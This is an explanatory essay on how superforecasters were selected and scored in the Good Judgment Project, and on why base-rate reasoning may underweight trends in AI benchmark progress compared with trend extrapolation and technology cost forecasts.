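# How well superforecasters predict rapid technological progress, and why they may underweight trends in AI capability

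## Who superforecasters are and how their skill was measured

Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to future events and organisers later score them against the outcomes. In 2021 and 2022, superforecasters gave low probabilities to several results in artificial intelligence that were achieved soon afterwards. People who study forecasting disagree about why this matters. A method that works for elections and wars may fail when a technology advances quickly, or the misses may be too few and too specific to support such a broad conclusion. Which interpretation is right depends largely on what kinds of forecasting superforecasters had been good at before.

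### From expert judgement to a government tournament

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and where it would lead. He began collecting expert predictions that events could prove right or wrong, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had estimated the chances of events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums up the book as finding that they did barely better than chimps throwing darts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) says they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. But experts who drew on many small ideas were less overconfident than those who explained everything with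 one big theory.

So some people might have real forecasting skill. In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, launched a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on the kinds of questions that intelligence agencies put to their analysts. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by 30 November 2011. IARPA alone chose the questions. By the time the tournament ended in 2015, more than 25,000 forecasters had made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016).

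Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, it beat the other four in each of the first two years, and IARPA then stopped funding them. Its forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They were mostly American men, and their average age was 36. The project paid them a small flat sum regardless of accuracy.

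### The Brier score and calibration

Tournaments need numerical probabilities because verbal forecasts are too easy to reinterpret afterwards. Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A probability attached to a precisely worded question with a deadline can't be reinterpreted in this way. Once the outcome is known, the question *resolves* and the organisers can score every forecast on it.

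The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire by June. If the ceasefire comes, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it does not, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who says 99% will average about 0.20. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe. Confident errors produce high scores, such as 0.90 for a 5% forecast of an event that then happens.

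The Good Judgment Project used an older version of the rule, which adds up the squared gaps for all the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance scores 0.5. The project's results below use this scale.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence about calibration, but a long run of surprises in the same direction is strong evidence if the questions don't all depend on the same underlying cause.

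Good forecasters must also discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination separately, using data from the tournament's fourth season. The combined forecasts of superforecaster teams and of ordinary teams had almost the same calibration error (0.009 and 0.008), so the superforecasters' whole advantage came from discrimination.

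### How the project chose its top 2 percent

After the first season, the project took the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental groups. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and spent the second season in five teams of twelve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared them with people working alone and with ordinary teams, some of whom had taken a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning. The table gives average Brier scores for the second season, grouped by how early or late people forecast while a question was open.

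| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when much more of the relevant news had come out.

If superforecasters had only been lucky, their accuracy should have slipped back towards the average the following year. The 2014 paper found no sign of that, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reported that their accuracy held up for two years in a row. Ordinary forecasters also differed consistently in accuracy. In 2015, Mellers and colleagues studied 743 of them, excluding superforecasters, over 199 questions. Their average score was 0.30,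 against 0.53 for someone who spread probability evenly over the possible answers. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups lasted for the rest of the two years.

Estimates differ on how well forecasters' accuracy in one year predicts their accuracy in the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, drawing on the 2015 book *Superforecasting* by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the year-to-year correlation was 0.65 across all forecasters and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The 70% presumably refers to performance, since Atanasov and colleagues describe a rule that let superforecasters keep the title unless they dropped out or asked to leave. The same researchers found lower correlations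 between consecutive seasons, 0.37 and 0.44, but they excluded anyone who reached the top 2%, which narrows the range of skill and tends to lower the correlation. Even so, a correlation of about 0.4 means that one season's ranking leaves most of the variation in the next season's unexplained.

Some of the superforecasters' lead may come from working together and from greater effort. The project grouped them with one another, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The fourth season provides a little evidence on this, because 122 superforecasters spent it trading alone in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Their market scored 0.173, against 0.215 for a market of 404 ordinary traders (lower is better). Traders were not randomly assigned to the two markets,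 but superforecasters do seem to keep a good part of their advantage when they work alone.

### How superforecasters make a forecast

AI Impacts condenses the method in Tetlock and Gardner's book into a few steps. One of the project's questions illustrates the method. In September 2011, forecasters had to say whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year.

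A forecaster first breaks the question into parts that are easier to estimate, here perhaps how often ships in those waters clash and how often a clash kills someone. The forecaster then looks for the *base rate*, how often the outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. That set is the *reference class*, and forecasting from it is called taking the *outside view*. The base rate for lethal clashes in a four-month period was roughly 20%, and the project's best forecasters started there. After that, the forecaster takes the *inside view*, considering the particulars and causes of the case at hand, and adjusts the estimate, usually with caution. The forecaster then keeps updating it, mostly in many small steps and occasionally in a large one. The best forecasters gradually lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death.

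On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams with training averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone (1.31) and far worse than a coin-flipper. Mellers and colleagues treat the killing as an event nobody could have predicted, which is fair, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But the result also shows that forecasters who start from past frequency score badly when a rare event happens.

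Using comparison classes seems to improve accuracy over many questions. The project asked trained forecasters to record which parts of the course they had used for each forecast. According to AI Impacts, forecasts that used comparison classes had the best average score, 0.17, while the next-best technique averaged 0.26. This is only a correlation, and forecasters may have used comparison classes on the questions where good ones were easy to find.

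The course taught forecasters to use base rates, and also to extrapolate over time when the quantity was continuous, so the official method allows following a trend. A second course, on imagining scenarios, warned against predicting too much change.

Superforecasters also make unusually fine distinctions between probabilities, such as 3% and 8%, and these distinctions make their forecasts more accurate. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that when researchers rounded forecasts to seven equal steps, the average error rose by 0.5% for untrained individuals and by 10.4% for superforecasters.

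### Pooling the forecasts

The last step is to combine many people's numbers, because errors that point in different directions partly cancel. A plain average or a median will do this. The Good Judgment Project went further: it dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. If *p* is the average, the adjusted forecast is

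*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

With *a* = 1.32, the value that Atanasov and colleagues report for superforecaster teams, an average of 70% becomes about 75%, and an average of 10% becomes about 5%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so their average is closer to 50% than their combined knowledge justifies.

On the 136 questions of the fourth season, this procedure scored 0.156 with the forecasts of 139 superforecasters and 0.203 with those of 430 ordinary team members. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts, since a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts still scored 0.166.

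The project's best-known result is its forecasters' lead over professional intelligence analysts. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the forecasters were 30% more accurate, even when the analysts had classified information. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community. According to a correction in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the lead came from the project's best pooling method rather than from superforecasters as such. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a generalist with a good record will beat a *domain expert*, someone chosen for knowledge of the subject.

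### What the record covers

The questions were short-term ones about politics, conflict and economics. Across all four seasons, the median question stayed open for 82 days, and three quarters stayed open for no more than 153. Over these time spans, superforecasters had a large advantage over regular forecasters. AI Impacts cites a comparison from the book in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

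The tournament provides almost no evidence about skill at forecasting more than a year or so ahead, partly because of how superforecasters are selected. To find the top 2%, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends starting with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. Using the same procedure with ten-year questions would take ten years. Tetlock has acknowledged that in the earlier research on experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

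The evidence also has a gap on technological progress, as AI Impacts noted in its review. There is reason to expect some of the skill to carry over, because people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and none of the practices behind their accuracy is specific to geopolitics. But knowledge of the subject also mattered. In the 2015 study, scores on a test of political knowledge correlated with accuracy as strongly as intelligence did, at about 0.22 each. A contest on world affairs therefore selects partly for knowledge of world affairs, which will not help forecasters with computer science.

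### Benchmarks and the state of the art

Most of the AI questions that superforecasters have since faced concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. For example, a system that solves 620 of 1,000 mathematics problems with known answers scores 62%, and anyone with the same problems can test another system and compare. The *state of the art* is the best score that any system has reached by a given date. When the best systems come close to full marks, the benchmark is *saturated*, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those systems apart. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that many benchmarks have reached that point soon after publication.

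ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict future events, with superforecasters as the human standard. It is an unusual benchmark in that it keeps adding new questions. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecasters, on an index where uninformative forecasts score 50 and perfect ones score 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the near-tie depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

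In the tournament of 2011 to 2015, forecasters mostly predicted whether a named event would happen before a deadline. For a typical benchmark question, they instead predict a number, the state of the art on some future date. That number often has a short history of earlier values, and by definition it cannot fall.

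## How base rates and trend lines lead to different forecasts

Forecasters may have to predict whether something unprecedented will happen by a certain date, or how high a number will be. They can use the past to answer both kinds of question, but they have to decide which part of it is relevant and what to assume will stay the same. Two people who agree on all the facts can make these choices differently and end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

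### An event that has never happened

A base rate is hard to use when there are no past successes, because it suggests a probability of zero even though many things happen for the first time. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a solution that assumes the event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening every year, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Each year without a success makes high values of *p* less plausible. After *n* such years, the chance that the next year also brings no success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

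The chance of no success in any of the next *m* years is the product of *m* such fractions:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Suppose someone asked two imaginary forecasters in 2022 whether an AI system would achieve some new feat within three years. The first counts failures from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. After 66 years without a success, the rule gives 3/70, or about 4%. The second counts from 2019, when (in this invented case) researchers first made a serious attempt. After three years without a success, the rule gives 3/7, or about 43%. The choice of reference class can therefore change a forecast substantially.

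Both starting points have problems. Counting from 1956 includes decades when computers were far too weak for the task. Counting from 2019 leaves so little evidence that the answer depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely. The average of those values is one half, so the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying.

### Semi-informative priors

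Davidson (2021) tried to make this kind of calculation less arbitrary in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before considering the detailed evidence. The report estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Counting from 1956 to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% if each month counted as a separate attempt.

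Davidson's main change was to replace the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of effort. If this is 1/*N* and the rest of Laplace's rule is unchanged, the chance of success in the next *m* years becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1). The table shows the results for the invented feat above.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2019 |
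|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.3% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

When the first-trial probability is low, the start date hardly matters, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. After 64 failures, Laplace's estimate of the yearly chance falls from 1/2 to 1/66, but an initial estimate of 1/300 falls only to 1/364.

The forecaster must still choose the first-trial probability, and Davidson used several reference classes to estimate it. The first is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed eleven past successes in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years, and derived a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The second is notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is resolved each year. The third is technologies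 that transformed work and society, whose rarity suggests a figure below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak, and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If failures are counted from 1956, that range gives a probability of between 1.5% and 9% for AGI by 2036, with a central estimate of 4%.

So the method makes the choice of reference class explicit and limits how much a poor choice can distort the forecast, but the forecaster still has to make that choice. The low numbers in the table's last two rows also don't apply to easier goals, because Davidson chose 1/50 and 1/300 with AGI in mind, and a narrower feat would warrant a higher first-trial probability.

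An attempt can also be defined as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to build AI systems, instead of a calendar year. This definition raises Davidson's central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, because computing power was growing quickly and many attempts would fit into the next decade. A base-rate calculation can therefore include a trend, depending on what is counted as an attempt. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several definitions of an attempt, is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

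The framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is getting closer. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. Some of it is easy to get for a benchmark.

### A rising score

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 10% over the past year, and forecasters have to predict the best score three years from now. The simplest prediction is a *no-change forecast* of 10%, which assumes the score will stay where it is. *Trend extrapolation* assumes that a measured rate of change will continue, but forecasters can measure that rate in several ways. If the score gains five percentage points every year, it reaches 25%. If it doubles every year, it reaches 80%, and a year later it would have to reach 160%, which is impossible.

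A third approach is to follow the *odds*, the ratio of problems solved to problems not solved. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Over the year, then, the odds grew by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. After three more years of the same growth they would be

(1/9) × (19/9)³ ≈ 1.05,

which is slightly better than even and corresponds to a score of about 51%.

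This is a straight line in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a fixed number adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. In the example, the log-odds were −2.94 a year ago and are −2.20 now. They rise by about 0.75 a year and reach 0.04 after three years, just above zero, which corresponds to a score of 50%. The score never exceeds 100%, however long the line continues.

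| Years from now | No change | Straight line | Straight line in log-odds | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 82% | impossible |

The choice of rule matters little over short periods. Over 82 days, the median length of a question in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, all four rules give between 10% and 12%. A forecaster could assume no change on many questions of that length and lose little accuracy, but make large errors by doing the same over three years.

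The framing of the question can also hide a trend. Suppose it asks whether any system will reach 50% within three years. Treating this as an event that has never happened ignores how close the best score is to 50%, because the event has not happened whether that score is 10% or 49%. A forecaster who frames it this way might use Laplace's rule and get almost any answer, depending on the start date. Extrapolating the trend in the log-odds of the score would instead put the chance near one half.

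### Why bounded scores tend to follow S-curves

A score that can't exceed 100% must eventually rise more slowly. It also rises slowly at first because problems vary in difficulty. If a benchmark has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, AI systems whose ability improves steadily will at first solve only the easy ones. The score then climbs quickly as they begin to solve the medium problems, and slows again when only the hardest remain. On a graph, the score forms a stretched S, which becomes nearly a straight line when converted to log-odds.

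Chess ratings are an example of a log-odds scale. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins on average about 9% of the points in their games. A player 200 points behind wins 24%, an equal player 50%, and one 200 points ahead 76%. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore seems hopeless against a champion for years, then overtakes the champion fairly quickly.

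In their 1995 textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). The paper says that most earlier attempts to forecast AI were much less successful, possibly because they aimed at vague targets such as "machine intelligence", which had no measure comparable to chess ratings.

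A real benchmark may not follow the curve. If its problems fall into an easy group and a hard group, progress can stall between the two. If some of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect system will score below 100%. Two data points are also very little evidence. In the example above, if last year's score had been 4% or 6% instead of 5%, the log-odds forecast would be 68% or 37%, respectively, while the straight-line forecast would be 28% or 22%. Log-odds extrapolation can predict a rapid rise, but it also magnifies small errors in the early scores, so a forecaster who uses it should allow for a wide range of outcomes.

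### Quantities without a ceiling

Some measures of AI have no upper limit. One is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the time horizon rose from half an hour to one hour in six months. If it kept growing in a straight line, it would gain half an hour every six months and reach four hours after three more years. If it kept doubling every six months, it would double six times in those three years and reach 64 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 512 hours.

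On this kind of question, a forecaster who extends a straight line can be wrong by a factor of sixteen after three years, even when forecasters agree completely about the past. People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. But no physical quantity can double forever, and forecasters can seldom tell from early data when the doubling will stop. An S-curve well below its ceiling looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In the benchmark example, the doubling forecast is 20% after one year and the log-odds forecast is 19%.

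### The case for the outside view

If extrapolation is this sensitive to a forecaster's choices, starting from comparable past cases may seem safer. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued for this approach in *Intuitive Prediction*, saying that people rely far too much on the particulars of a case and neglect what happened in similar ones. A builder who imagines each stage of a project may see that each delay is unlikely but miss that at least one is very likely. Asking how long similar projects usually take avoids this mistake.

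Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, its members estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence, and bases his argument on more general grounds. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed the inside view for excessive optimism in business decisions as well.

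The 1977 paper also explains how to combine the two kinds of information. Suppose a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher's guesses are moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.6 between guesses and sales, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The less reliable the guesses, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

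The same correction would lower a steep benchmark forecast. Suppose comparable benchmarks typically reached 25% after three years, and a forecaster's trend line gives 51%. With the same correlation of 0.6, the corrected forecast is about 41%. This correction will reduce the average error over many questions if the forecaster is right that trend lines are unreliable, but the forecasts will repeatedly be too low if AI is improving faster than it did in the comparison cases.

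Kahneman and Tversky foresaw part of this objection. They conceded that their method is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond anything previously observed, but replied that a forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptional cases will wrongly identify many others as exceptional. This reply is good for book sales, because most books are ordinary, but weaker for the state of the art on a benchmark, because each new record is by definition better than every earlier result.

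Their paper also contains part of the remedy. They noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage over budget. Someone forecasting benchmark scores can similarly compare yearly improvements instead of the scores themselves. The past then contains many examples of improvement, and a new record is no longer exceptional.

### Choosing a reference class to suit the answer

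The economist Robin Hanson defended broad use of the outside view in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that no outside view of AI's arrival existed because no past events were similar enough. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who chooses a reference class after hearing the question already has an idea of what answer that class will give. Hanson agreed that selecting data this way could introduce bias, but thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

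Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". His example was AI that improves itself. One participant classed it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, which he said had a success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and projected that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that, if forced to choose, he would class it with the origin of life and the start of human design, and would expect an even larger break with the past. These reference classes gave incompatible forecasts, and the choice between them depended on theories about what AI is.

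Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when the new case resembles past cases as closely as those cases resemble each other. In one study he cites, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline in the past. A forecaster who knows this can safely ignore the students' plans. Hanson replied beneath the post that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He thinks the important question is how well grounded the concepts behind each comparison are.

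Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought base rates couldn't answer some technological questions. In 1977 they described the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as essentially unique problems, with little or no relevant evidence from similar cases. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the method has limits, but it doesn't show that any particular AI question is beyond them. A question about a benchmark has many more natural comparisons than a question about when AGI will arrive.

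### Trend lines as outside views

The term "outside view" has also become vague. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists methods that people have called by this name, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys, and distrust of anything that sounds strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. A hunch labelled an "outside view" can therefore gain credibility from evidence that supports a different method. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. One critic replied that people misuse many useful words, and another that it is still worth distinguishing outside arguments, which rely on patterns, from inside arguments, which rely on mechanisms.

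Trend extrapolation relies on patterns, so someone can extend a line of benchmark scores without a theory of how AI systems work. In the discussion under *The Weak Inside View*, an earlier post in the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, one commenter complained that the other side was "just extending the same graph on outward", while he was using causal reasoning to predict a speed-up. In that exchange, the inside view predicted faster change than the trend line, which was the outside view.

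Two forecasters can therefore disagree about AI progress while both relying entirely on the past, so not every disagreement is between base rates and inside knowledge. One may predict 10% because they expect the level to stay the same, while the other predicts 51% because they expect the odds to keep growing at the same rate. Even Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting England's share of a future transport market by starting from its present shares in various technologies and adjusting for the long-term trend in its position in world trade.

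But extrapolation doesn't always count as an outside view. Kahneman's textbook team estimated its finishing date partly from how long the first two chapters had taken. He describes this as an inside-view mistake, because those chapters were easier and the team was at its most enthusiastic when it wrote them. Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation as an outside-view method, but as an inside-view one when someone argues that a particular trend is the right one to extend.

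A forecaster can reduce the ambiguity by asking how often similar trends have continued for another three years. That frequency is a base rate in the original sense, and it depends on how other fast-moving technologies have developed.

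## The record of forecasts about technologies other than AI

Researchers studying how long technology trends last usually use costs, because firms and governments have recorded them for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each past year, they predicted later costs using only the costs recorded up to then.

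### How far ahead a cost trend can be extended

Their model generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. In the model,

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Every shock has a permanent effect, because next year's change starts from this year's cost. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, the model predicts that the price will fall at the old rate from its new, higher level, rather than return to the old trend line.

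To forecast the cost τ years ahead, a forecaster adds τ times the average past change to the latest value. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past yearly changes, *m*, and the effect of any mistake in that estimate grows in proportion to τ. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

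(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from the error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate *K*, and it is close to 1 unless *m* is small.

Suppose a product costs $1 today, its drift is −0.10 (a fall of about 9.5% a year) and *K* is 0.15. These figures are close to those for solar panels. The table shows the central forecast and the typical error, given as the factor by which the actual cost is likely to be higher or lower than the forecast.

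| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error with 33 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 5 | $0.61 | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| 10 | $0.37 | 1.75 | 3.20 |
| 20 | $0.14 | 2.41 | 8.34 |

A forecaster with data on 33 past changes can say that the product will probably cost between 21 and 64 cents in ten years. With only five changes, the same calculation gives a range from 12 cents to $1.18, which includes the possibility of no progress. Many AI benchmarks have even shorter histories.

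Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Unusually good years tend to follow one another, which makes long-range errors larger. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors grew with the horizon roughly as the model implies. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. The two estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panel prices would be as high in 2030 as in 2013.

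These results probably make trend extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. They chose which to drop using each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a *K* of 0.83, so an unfavorable fluctuation of ordinary size could cancel a year's progress.

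The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to Farmer and Lafond, Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013 on nearly the same data, and Moore's and Wright's roughly tied for first. The tie makes sense because the two laws give the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially.

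### Energy forecasts

Specialists in renewable energy have mostly expected too little progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for estimates with ranges of uncertainty. Others came from simple models based on Moore's law or Wright's law. The models' ranges captured the actual costs more often, and their central forecasts were closer.

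But all the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. So a failure to extend the trend can explain why the experts did worse than the models, but not the error they shared. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Neither cost model includes such policies, so both will underestimate progress when a new subsidy speeds up a technology. The experts, who could have considered policy, also tended to give narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs.

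*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the cost of wind power also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. In a second survey, in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what those surveyed in 2015 had expected.

Official projections have had similar problems. Governments and agencies plan with energy-economy models, which simulate how energy supply and demand respond to prices and policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these models have overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. The best-known examples are the International Energy Agency's main scenarios, which repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing.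 The agency says its scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not forecasts, though many readers have used them as forecasts.

Energy forecasters have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Superforecasters later overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture. The size of the units may be part of the reason. Factories make solar panels by the million and can improve them with each batch, while a nuclear plant is a huge construction project. Meng and colleagues' models also predict lower costs in 2030 for the more modular technologies. A forecaster who concluded from solar power that experts always underestimate progress would have been badly wrong about nuclear power.

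### Forecasts decades ahead

Studies covering a wider range of technologies have found no general tendency to underestimate the speed of progress. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 reports, which Open Philanthropy had helped to choose. The reports were published between 1964 and 2000 and covered technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. Of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, Mullins's team could check 435 against what happened. A forecast counted as a success if the gap between the predicted and actual dates was no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, or three years for a ten-year forecast.

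By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy. Across all subjects, events were equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found the same balance in an earlier set of predictions about technology alone.

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

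| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The reports differed in much more than their methods, so this is weaker support for trends over experts than it looks. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some of its predictions were so vague that the team struggled to interpret them. One was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the US Army had used the bazooka since 1942. Half of the successes for quantitative trends came from a single NASA report on space.

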